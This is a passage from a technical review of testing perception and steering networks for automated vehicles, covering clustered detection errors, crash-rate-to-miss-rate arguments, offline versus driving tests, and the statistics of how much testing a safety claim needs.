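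For moving objects, testers need a second set of sensors. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes tests in which a reference system observes the same scene as the system under test, and the tester compares the two. The reference system also has errors, and Hoss and colleagues list reference data among the areas where they found no sufficient solution. Labels from a simulator avoid human mistakes but can still distort the score, as SMIRK's stray pixel did.

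### Scattered misses and long runs of misses

Even with perfect labels, detectors with the same 95% recall can behave very differently. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera at 30 frames a second records 180 images of a stop sign ahead. Twenty such approaches give 3,600 images, and a detector with 95% recall misses the sign in 180 of them. It might miss each sign in nine scattered frames, which would hardly affect the vehicle, or in the first nine frames, which would delay detection by 0.3 seconds. It might also detect 19 signs in every frame and never detect the twentieth, in which case the car would drive through that stop sign.

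False detections can also cluster. A rate of 1% produces 18 a minute, which later software can easily discard if they are isolated. If all 18 occur in consecutive images, the vehicle has apparent evidence of a stop sign for 0.6 seconds, perhaps long enough to make it start braking.

Defenders of per-frame requirements can reply that the driving software combines many frames before it acts. For example, it might accept a sign once the detector has reported it in three of the last five frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector with 95% recall would satisfy this rule in 99.9% of five-frame windows, and with false detections in 1% of frames, the vehicle would accept a non-existent sign about once an hour at most.

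But errors in successive frames are not independent. A sign half hidden by a branch is still half hidden a thirtieth of a second later, and an advertisement that resembles a stop sign in one frame will resemble one in the next. The three-out-of-five rule does not filter out either kind of error. The reply therefore holds only if developers also test how the detector's errors cluster. For each sign, they could report the longest run of misses and the distance at which the software first accepted it. SMIRK's requirement on five-image sequences is a simple test of this kind.

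The software that combines the frames also needs its own evidence, because tests of the detector alone would not reveal faults in it. Paterson and colleagues describe a limited-capacity database of detected objects, so the software has to merge some objects and discard others. It could discard a real sign that the detector had found, or merge two signs into one.

A detector that places a good box around a pedestrian in every frame could still contribute to an accident if it keeps changing the pedestrian's class. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal accident in which a self-driving car's software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and changed its predictions of the pedestrian's path. The paper criticises existing metrics for taking too little account of consistency over time and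 the vulnerability of other road users.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

To justify a limit on missed detections, engineers have to work backwards from the harm they want to prevent. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that published safety cases left out this step. One template they reviewed includes sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

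Their own template starts with an upper limit on the probability that an error of perception causes a crash. Engineers divide this limit among hazards, such as failing to brake for a stopped car, and reserve a share for hazards that the analysis has overlooked. For each hazard, they multiply three quantities:

- how often the vehicle meets the situation
- the probability that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors
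- the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash

They estimate the middle quantity separately for conditions that make detection harder, such as rain or crowded streets. A formula then relates the dangerous sequence to the single-frame error rate, which a component test can measure.

Salay and colleagues studied one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for the detector PointPillars. It processes ten scans a second from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The test data came from Karlsruhe, Germany, on clear summer days, and the vehicle's top speed was 40 km/h. From a physical analysis and simulations, they concluded that in the worst case the vehicle would crash if it stopped braking for 0.48 seconds, or five scans. The tracking software drops a car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive scans. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, out of at most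 55 scans in one approach.

They then counted how often the detector missed the car directly ahead. They left out errors on other objects, because those errors would not have interrupted the braking.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
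| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, using the upper limit | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

The probability of a dangerous sequence, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 0.01%, or one approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that probability, although they make up only about 4% of all scenes and the detector's measured miss rate was lower in them. The upper limit is high because there were only 67 crowded frames.

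Salay and colleagues assume that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash and that the car approaches a stopped vehicle once every 500 metres. This gives a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second of driving, which looks small because the interval is so short. At one crash in 10,000 approaches, the car would crash once in about 5,000 kilometres, or roughly 320 times per million miles. The sample claim in the template they criticised allowed 89 crashes per million miles from all causes.

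The result is an upper limit, and parts of the calculation are very cautious. For instance, it counts any 14 misses as dangerous, even if they are too scattered for the tracking software to lose track of the car. But the true risk could be much higher than the limit, because the formula treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in a thousand were of a kind that the detector never recognises, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be ten times their limit. If all the misses came from such cars, it would be about 500 times the limit. The measured miss rate would be 5.2% in every case, so a count of missed frames cannot distinguish between them.

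Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. Engineers would then need to know how common the unusual ones are, and the test set would have to include complete image sequences of a vehicle approaching them. Despite this weakness, the template lets developers justify each number in the detector's requirements. A retrained detector also takes less work to assess, because only the measured error rates change and engineers can recalculate the rest.

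### Experiments that compare image tests with driving tests

A more direct approach is to test the same network both ways and compare the results. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues did this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), using three networks that calculate a steering angle directly from camera images. The study extends their conference paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which they presented as the first empirical comparison of its kind.

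The comparison used 90 scenarios generated in a commercial driving simulator, with different roads, traffic and weather. In the image test, each network processed a recorded sequence and passed if its steering angle differed from the correct one by less than 2.5 degrees on average. In the driving test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The table gives the number of scenarios for each combination of image-test and driving-test results.

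| Network | Passed both | Passed images, failed driving | Failed images, passed driving | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The image test and the driving test gave different verdicts in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed the image test and failed the driving test. Across the three networks, the image test caught only 74 of the 224 driving failures. The networks failed the driving test so often that a test that failed them in every scenario would have matched the driving verdict 83% of the time.

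Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small errors that add up. In one scenario, the network's error was below one degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. They had based the 2.5-degree limit on an error lasting 2.7 seconds, but a smaller error in the same direction can cause the same drift if it lasts longer. In an image test, the network's output doesn't affect the next image, so the drift never develops.

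Developers could skip the driving test under any conditions where it reliably agreed with the image-by-image test. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions in more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. Their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time, and the rules for the three networks had little in common.

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated the comparison and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that the original image test had two flaws. The test averaged the error over a whole scenario, so a long stretch of good steering could hide a few bad seconds before a failure. It also took the correct steering angles from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network and so had different views of the road.

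They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to steer a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of the car around a matching track. To provoke failures, they degraded the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. They calculated the steering error only over the three seconds before the car left the road. For each image in that window, they took the correct angle from the most similar training image of the same part of the track.

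In simulation, the image test now agreed with the driving test in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, the reported figures were 83% and 86%, although the counts in the paper's table give 81% for Chauffeur. In the simulator, the image test missed two of the 36 failures with the three-second window. With the earlier averaging over whole scenarios, it missed 20 according to the paper's table and 26 according to its text.

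This is strong evidence that the errors behind a failure show up in individual images and that a long average hides them. It doesn't show that an image test can replace a driving test, because Stocco and colleagues needed the driving test to tell them where the car had left the road and so which three seconds to choose. The images in that window also came from the drive itself, so they included views from a car leaving the road, which an ordinary test set may lack. The failure-free cases are weaker evidence, because all 18 for each network came from a single lap.

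The image test also raised four or five false alarms for each network on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues examined the false alarms for Autumn and found that the network had often steered differently from the human driver without endangering the car. In one bend, the driver steered moderately right, while the network steered fully right and stayed on the track. SMIRK's badly fitting boxes are the equivalent for a detector, because they counted as false detections but would still have triggered the right response.

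Both experiments tested steering networks, so their results may not apply to object detectors, for which similar comparisons are hard to find. An error by a steering network moves the car immediately, whereas tracking software can maintain an object's track through an isolated miss by the detector. Image tests of detectors may therefore raise more false alarms than those of steering networks. But if the detector misses the object for long enough, the tracking software drops it and the car stops braking. The car is then closer to the object and moving faster than if it had kept braking, and no recorded sequence contains the images it has to process.

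Even so, driving tests can't replace image tests. Each simulation by Ul Haq and colleagues took up to 30 minutes, while a detector can process thousands of stored images in that time. Image tests can also show why a vehicle succeeded. Hoss and colleagues cite guidance from the US road safety agency that recommends testing the output of perception as well as the vehicle's path, because the output shows how far away an obstacle was when the vehicle detected it and whether the vehicle estimated its position and size correctly. A car that stops in time after detecting a pedestrian very late would pass a driving test, but an image test would show how small the margin was.

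### Errors weighted by their consequences

If ordinary scores predict driving poorly, a score that gives more weight to dangerous errors might predict it better. Salay and colleagues count only misses of the car directly ahead, while other researchers calculate a weight for each error. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises mAP for treating all errors equally and proposes measuring the effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision after each one. The method first checks whether the vehicle and the object could reach each other, then combines the single-frame results over the object's whole track.

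Recall gives a missed obstacle the same weight at 60 metres as at 20 metres, although the miss affects the braking required very differently. Assuming constant braking, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared to stop within 60 metres and at 4.8 to stop within 20 metres. If the detector misses the obstacle for one second, the car travels almost 14 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 2.1 metres per second squared in the first case, which is still gentle braking, and almost 16 in the second, which is far more than ordinary brakes and tyres can provide.

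*EPSM* (2025) combines a safety score for objects with one for lanes, since the danger of missing a car can depend on which lane it is in. The paper tests the combined score on DeepAccident, a data set of accident scenarios, and reports that it identified dangerous errors that conventional metrics missed. This shows that the two kinds of score rank errors differently. Researchers would have to run complete vehicles, real or simulated, with each kind of error to find out which ranking better predicts crashes.

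The closest evidence comes from systems that plan the vehicle's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods' scores on recorded data with their scores when controlling a simulated car. The traditional score measures the distance between the planned path and a reference path. Its rank correlation with driving quality was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90.

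Eight methods are a small sample, and a high correlation in ranking doesn't show that any of them is safe. The individual parts of the score are less encouraging for safety, because progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while the collision score reached only 0.45. The study attributes the low figure to a ceiling effect, in which most methods did so well on collisions that their scores barely differed. A weighted score for detectors could have the same problem if dangerous errors are rare in the test data.

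Salay and colleagues suggest an experiment that could supply the missing evidence for detectors. Engineers would simulate many approaches to a stopped car, insert errors into the detector's output, count the crashes, and check whether a weighted score predicts them better than recall does. The inserted misses would have to occur in runs, as a real detector's do, because independent misses at a rate of 5.2% would almost never produce the nine in a row that make the tracking software stop tracking the car.

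## How much testing a claim needs: the statistical theory

A low miss rate in a test may be due to luck, so a safety case needs an upper limit on the true rate, like the one Salay and colleagues used in their lidar study. Statistical theory shows how to calculate the limit that a set of tests can support, and how many tests a given limit requires. The formulas rest on assumptions that often don't hold for driving data.

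### Independent encounters

Suppose a detector misses a proportion p of stop signs, and a tester records n encounters, each a single pass by one sign. If the encounters are independent, the probability that the detector misses none of the signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses exactly 5% of signs has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, of missing none in 59 encounters. If a detector misses none in 59 encounters, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of signs.

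Here, 95% confidence means that a detector that does not meet the claim would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

To show with confidence 1 − α that the probability of a miss per encounter is below p, a test needs n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p) encounters without a miss. At 95% confidence and small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p, so a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 needs about 30,000 encounters. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from a fault, applies the same reasoning to distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the standard's formula, which divides −ln(α) by the acceptable number of hazardous events per kilometre. At 95% confidence, a limit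 of one event in 10,000 kilometres requires about 30,000 kilometres without an event.

A few misses do not rule out the claim, but they lengthen the test. The table gives the encounters needed at 95% confidence.

| Misses in the test | To support detection of at least 95% | To support fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 208 | 105,000 |
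| 10 | 336 | 170,000 |

The shortest test rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses only 1% of signs, a fifth of the rate the claim allows, still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 signs and failing. It would almost certainly pass the test that allows 10 misses in 336 signs.

Testers have to fix the length of the test and the number of misses allowed in advance. Suppose the developers repeat the 59-encounter test on new signs until their detector passes. A detector that misses 5% of signs has a 4.8% chance of passing each attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

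*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to a stop-sign detector for German roads. The target is 99.99% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.2% of signs. To meet it, the detector may miss no more than 148 signs in a test on 100,000 images with a stop sign. A detector that misses exactly 0.2% of signs would miss 200 on average.

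### Many images of the same object

Kläs and colleagues count every image as a separate test, although a detector's errors tend to repeat in successive frames of one encounter. Their count would be right if each image showed a different sign on a different occasion.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let ρ be the correlation between the detector's errors on two images from the same encounter. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the detector always finds the object in every image or in none. The number of misses in m images has m variance terms of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p). Adding them up gives mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], so correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of images by that factor gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative:

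effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images of pedestrians from 1,848 runs, or about 110 images per run. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same run, they are equivalent to about 3,700 independent images. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 17,000, and a correlation of 1 would give 1,848, the number of runs. If the detector had found the pedestrian in every image, treating all the images as independent would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.0015%. With 3,700 independent images, the limit would be 0.08%, about 55 times higher.

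The published counts show that SMIRK's misses clustered. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images. If those misses had been independent, about three sequences of five images would have contained two or more of them, but the team counted 201 such sequences. Testers who cannot estimate the correlation between misses can avoid needing it by counting encounters instead of images. They then have to decide what counts as a failed encounter, such as one in which the software accepts a sign too late for the car to stop.

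Encounters can be correlated too. The 1,848 runs show only three human figures, and the detector may have trouble with a particular figure in all 616 runs that show it. For a claim about people new to the detector, the sample size is three. If the detector succeeds with all three, the 95% upper limit on the share of new appearances on which it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. SMIRK with its anomaly detector seems to have failed with one of the three, the construction worker, which raises the limit to 86%. To support a claim of 95% success with new appearances, the team would have needed 59 figures chosen at random from the people a car will encounter, but the simulator's catalogue had only eight. Similarly, a test car that passes the same 59 stop signs every day for a month provides a sample of only 59 signs.

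Long spells of similar weather cause another kind of dependence. If a detector misses signs only in fog, a tester could drive through a fog-free summer without recording a miss, and more fog-free days would add no information about how the detector performs in fog. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models such dependence by treating the probability that one failure follows another as a separate unknown. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how much confidence an assessor can justify when unsure whether successive results are independent.

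In the paper's example, the assessor wants to claim a failure probability below 1%. If the assessor assumes that the test results are independent, confidence in the claim rises steadily as results without a failure accumulate. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a longer run without failures makes it more plausible that all the results come from one long spell of easy conditions. This confidence is the worst case over all the beliefs that the assessor's evidence permits, and it starts to fall later when the assessor has good grounds for believing in independence. Testers can strengthen those grounds by spreading encounters over many days, routes and seasons.

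### Test sets with too many hard cases

A detector's overall miss rate depends on where and when people use it. Software engineers call the relative frequency of each kind of input the operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the ODD, which lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. A tester who knows the profile can calculate the overall miss rate by multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of inputs and adding the results.

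This lets testers use a test set full of hard cases, such as the verification data that Paterson and colleagues recommend for stop signs, and still estimate performance in service. In the invented example below, a third of the test encounters are in fog, compared with only 1% of encounters in service.

| Condition | Share in service | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
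| Rain | 9% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Fog | 1% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The detector misses 175 of 3,000 signs in the test, or 5.8%, and would fail a requirement to detect 95% of signs. Weighted by the shares in service, its miss rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 0.78%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.1%, so it would pass comfortably. On a foggy coast, where the shares were 70%, 20% and 10%, the same test results would give a miss rate of 2.25%.

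In fog, the detector misses nearly one sign in seven, which is unacceptable whichever of the two averages is used. If the requirement applies to every condition, as in Paterson and colleagues' example, each condition needs enough encounters to be tested separately.

Reweighting also needs a fair sample within each condition. If the testers chose the thickest fog they could find, 15% overstates the miss rate in ordinary fog. They can correct for this by importance sampling, which gives each encounter a weight equal to its probability in service divided by its probability in the test. Suppose heavy rain makes up 2% of rainy encounters in service but 50% of those in the test. Each heavy-rain encounter then has a weight of 0.04, and every other rainy encounter has a weight of 1.96. The method becomes unreliable when the test includes too few encounters of a common kind, because a single miss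 with a large weight can change the result substantially. It fails if the testers leave a condition out, because there are no encounters to weight.

The shares are estimates. Zhao and colleagues list the profile among the open problems for automated vehicles, because it is hard to measure over a whole ODD and changes with new roads and roadworks. A safety case that relies on reweighting should therefore also include the result recalculated with less favourable shares.

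Hard cases are also used to find faults so that developers can fix them. Whether they do this better than ordinary driving depends on where the faults are. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simple model, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose a fault causes a miss in 1 encounter in 1,000. A tester who samples 1,000 encounters from the operational profile has a 63% chance of finding it. Another tester divides the ODD into 20 conditions and tests each 50 times. If the fault occurs only in a condition that makes up 0.2% of driving, it causes a miss in half of the encounters there, and the second tester is practically certain to find it. If it occurs only in a condition that makes up half of driving, it causes a miss in 1 encounter in 500 there, and the second tester's chance of finding it drops to about 10%.

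Labels often cost more than recordings, but when the miss rate is moderate, a statistical method can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a large, slow model checks a detector's results on 100,000 encounters, and people check a random 1,000 of them. The tester estimates the miss rate from the model's verdicts, then corrects it by the average difference between the model's verdicts and the people's. If the true miss rate is 5%, and the model and the people disagree in 1% of encounters, the result is about as precise as 4,500 human checks. People must choose the 1,000 encounters at random and label them correctly. The method is little help when misses are very rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain no misses, so the tester could not tell whether the model had overlooked them.

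### What earlier evidence can contribute

The classical formulas leave out what engineers knew before the test, so showing that failures are very rare takes an impractical amount of testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that road tests alone cannot show that failures are this rare, and that any other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before the tests.

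Bayesian statistics combines an assessor's beliefs from before the test with the test results. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate was before the test. Few engineers could defend such a distribution, and the answer depends heavily on its details when a test produces few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example 90% confidence that the system meets an engineering goal. The method then finds the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the least support to the claim.

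Applied to a detector, the calculation has three main inputs:

- p, the miss rate that the assessor wants to rule out, here 1 in 10,000
- ε, the stricter engineering goal, here 1 in 100,000
- θ, the assessor's confidence before the test that the detector meets the goal

For a test without misses, the worst case puts all the assessor's confidence on a miss rate of exactly ε and all the doubt on a rate just above p. After n encounters, the confidence that the miss rate is no higher than p is

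θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 in the detector's favour. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. This takes about 8,300 encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 by the classical formula. If θ is 50%, it takes about 32,700, and if θ is 10%, about 57,100.

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal accidents. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is as safe as human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident of this.

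Most of the reduction in testing comes from the prior confidence, which is the weakest part of the argument for a learned detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers believed. A learned detector has no such simple design to verify. Good records of its training data and internal tests may justify some optimism, but deciding that they support a figure of 90% is a matter of judgement. The assessor must also avoid using the same test results both to set θ and to update it, because that would count them twice.

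A single miss can also erase the benefit of a strong prior. Suppose the detector misses one sign, and the assessor can rule out only miss rates below 1 in a billion. The assessor must then allow for the possibility that a detector meeting the goal would be almost perfect. One miss would be very surprising from such a detector but unremarkable from a poor one, so the required number of encounters rises from 8,300 to about 123,000. The classical requirement rises from 30,000 to 47,000. If misses are at all likely during the test, as they are for most detectors, conservative Bayesian inference may require more testing than the classical method.

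The prior also limits the claim, since no amount of testing can support one stricter than the engineering goal. The worst-case distribution is conservative only for the claim it was derived for. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for a different quantity, such as the expected failure rate, can produce an answer that is too optimistic.

How much the old tests count after retraining depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version of a vehicle needs when its predecessor has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than a fresh assessment of the old version would have taken. Retraining a detector can improve its average performance and still introduce new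 misses, so certainty would be hard to justify.

Records of past failures must also give the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can either overlook a danger or raise a false alarm, and a log that doesn't distinguish between the two. Treating all failures alike is cautious if there have been none, but may not be once one has occurred. After a single failure, assessors who do this can conclude that a modest number of further successes will restore confidence, when a calculation that separates the two types may require a thousand times as many. Depending on the prior evidence, it may even show that no number would be enough. If the log doesn't record the types, assessors can repeat the calculation for every possible division of the failures into types and use the lowest resulting confidence.

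### Redundant detectors on a driverless train

Engineers can also try to reduce the testing needed by combining detectors. Suppose a driverless train has two obstacle detectors and brakes if either reports something on the track. If each misses 1 obstacle in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. Testers need 299 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below 1% for one detector, but 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 by testing the pair directly. Assuming independence therefore replaces about 99% of the testing.

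Even a small correlation between the two detectors' misses removes much of the benefit of using both. If each detector has a miss rate p, and ρ is now this correlation, both miss an obstacle with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1%, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 11 in 10,000.

Shared difficulties can easily produce a correlation of that size, even if the detectors have no components or training data in common. If poor visibility accounts for a tenth of all encounters, and each of two detectors misses 10% of obstacles in poor visibility and none in good visibility, each has an overall miss rate of 1%. In poor visibility both miss an obstacle 1% of the time, so the joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times what it would be if their misses were independent. A third detector of the same kind would reduce the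 joint rate to 1 in 10,000, instead of the 1 in a million expected under independence.

A small test can't establish whether the detectors' errors are independent. In 300 encounters, two independent detectors would have a 97% chance of never missing the same obstacle, but detectors with a correlation of 0.1 would still have a 72% chance. To show directly that the joint rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers still need 30,000 encounters.

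Testers can narrow the gap by measuring the miss rates separately in each condition and multiplying only rates from the same condition. In the example above, this gives the correct figure of 1 in 1,000. But it works only if the testers have identified every condition that makes obstacles harder for both detectors to detect. Using different kinds of sensor helps because fewer conditions affect both, though thick fog can impair both a camera and a lidar. Any remaining claim of independence has to rest on an engineering argument about causes, and the safety case should state the claim as an assumption. Adding detectors also causes more unnecessary braking, since a train that brakes on any detector's report will brake for the false detections of all of them.

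### Remaining doubt in the safety case

Safety cases report test results as numbers, but often describe doubts about labels or unusual conditions only in text. Kläs and colleagues include some of these doubts in the calculation with the test result. Their stop-sign detector may make dangerous errors at a rate of at most 0.2%, where a dangerous error is a miss that the detector passes on without a warning. They then ask how low a miss rate the test must establish, at 99.99% confidence, once other sources of error account for part of that 0.2%.

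| Factors in the calculation | Highest miss rate allowed | Allowed if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a runtime check that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also a position check that catches 49.5% of use outside those conditions | 0.25% | 0.15% |

For use outside the intended conditions, such as a drive into France, Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails, because nobody has tested it there. They also assume that each wrong label hides a dangerous miss. With test results alone and 0.1% of labels wrong, the detector is allowed to miss at most 63 of the 100,000 signs, instead of 148. The assumption about labels is pessimistic, but difficult images tend to cause errors by both labellers and detectors, so a milder assumption would need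 evidence.

The 30% credit for runtime checks is the lower limit, at 99.99% confidence, from an example in which the check catches 85 of about 200 misses (42.5%). Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to general detectors of unfamiliar images, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. A position check can receive credit because developers can estimate how often it would recognise that a car had left Germany. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle responds safely to every warning, and it does not penalise false warnings.

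The estimate of 0.05% for use outside the intended conditions comes partly from experts, and Kläs and colleagues accept that statistics alone cannot supply it. They also leave other data problems, including biased samples and correlated images, for later work. If the 100,000 images in their example showed each sign ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same sign, they would provide only as much evidence as about 18,000 independent images. The permitted number of misses would then drop from 148 to around 80, even with perfect labels.

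*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) is more sceptical about reducing all doubt to one probability. It adopts a four-level scale of uncertainty. The first level is randomness in the world itself, and the second is uncertainty that a confidence interval can express. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid, and the fourth is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to assign probabilities. A binomial bound covers only the first two. If the test images leave out a type of stop sign, the bound does not widen, and adding more images of the usual types narrows it further.

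The paper therefore adds separate confidence arguments, as does the early York pattern by Picardi and colleagues. In these arguments, engineers justify the stated context, the evidence or a step of reasoning. For a claim that a detector finds 95% of stop signs, they might defend the operational profile as context, the labels as evidence, and the step from images to encounters as reasoning. For each, they identify the remaining gaps and explain why these are too small to matter.

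Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They ask engineers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be wrong. Engineers start with the confidence in the claim that the statistics support, and reduce it for each unresolved defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the arithmetic for combining these doubts a research topic, and expect that engineers will often have to judge in words whether a doubt still matters.

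Rough arithmetic can show where more testing would be wasted. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence from a test and a 10% doubt that the test set represents the roads where the car will drive. If an unrepresentative test gives no support to the claim, and the assessor treats both figures as probabilities, the combined doubt is at most 15%, leaving at least 85% confidence in the claim. Recording many more encounters of the same kind could remove almost all of the 5% statistical doubt, but confidence would still not rise above about 90%. To raise it further, the assessor would have to find out whether the test set represents those roads.

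## Whether the test cases cover the conditions of use

To check whether a test set represents the roads where a car will drive, an assessor needs a list of the conditions on those roads. Testers can then count how many of those conditions appear in the test images. The count is easy to make, but it depends heavily on which conditions the list includes.

### From an ODD to a list of test conditions

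An ODD often starts as a short description, such as British roads in daylight and variable weather. To turn this into test conditions, testers name the features that can vary, such as rain or the distance to the crossing. They divide each feature into a few values and note which values cannot occur together. ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, provides a taxonomy for describing an automated vehicle's ODD.

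Gauerhof and colleagues also listed features that such a description might leave out, including how much of the pedestrian is hidden and wear such as a scratched lens. When they looked for each feature in the JAAD videos, they found children and a man pushing a buggy, but no umbrellas, waterproof jackets or people with disabilities. The videos came from only five locations, and most from a single one.

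Even when a condition is on the list, its label may cover cases that differ in important ways. On JAAD, the detector did better in snow than overall. For unobscured pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the log-average miss rate was 39.30% in snow and 46.78% overall. But the snow in these images lies on the ground, so the result does not show how well the detector works when snow is falling in front of the camera.

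The list may also omit features that matter to the detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that the system-level limits of an ODD do not always match the data limits that matter to the model. Few engineers would think to list types of clothing, yet clothing may explain why SMIRK missed the construction worker.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) takes two measures of coverage from work by De Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is the share of the driving data that the catalogue of scenarios covers. If a team's catalogue has 50 kinds of scenario and the team has recordings of all 50, it scores 100% on the first measure. If 4% of its recorded driving fits none of the 50 kinds, it scores 96% on the second, which shows that the catalogue is incomplete.

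### Every combination of six features

The stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues has six features with three or four values each, giving 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One of their data requirements asks for images of every viable combination. They describe how to record each image's feature values, and report that they had too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They do not report how many combinations the images cover.

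To show that a detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination of conditions, testers need 59 encounters without a miss. With one image from each encounter, all 1,728 combinations require 101,952 images. Excluding impossible combinations reduces the total, but many of the others are too rare for testers to collect enough images on the road. If a combination occurs once in 100,000 encounters, they would have to record about 5.9 million encounters to obtain 59 examples.

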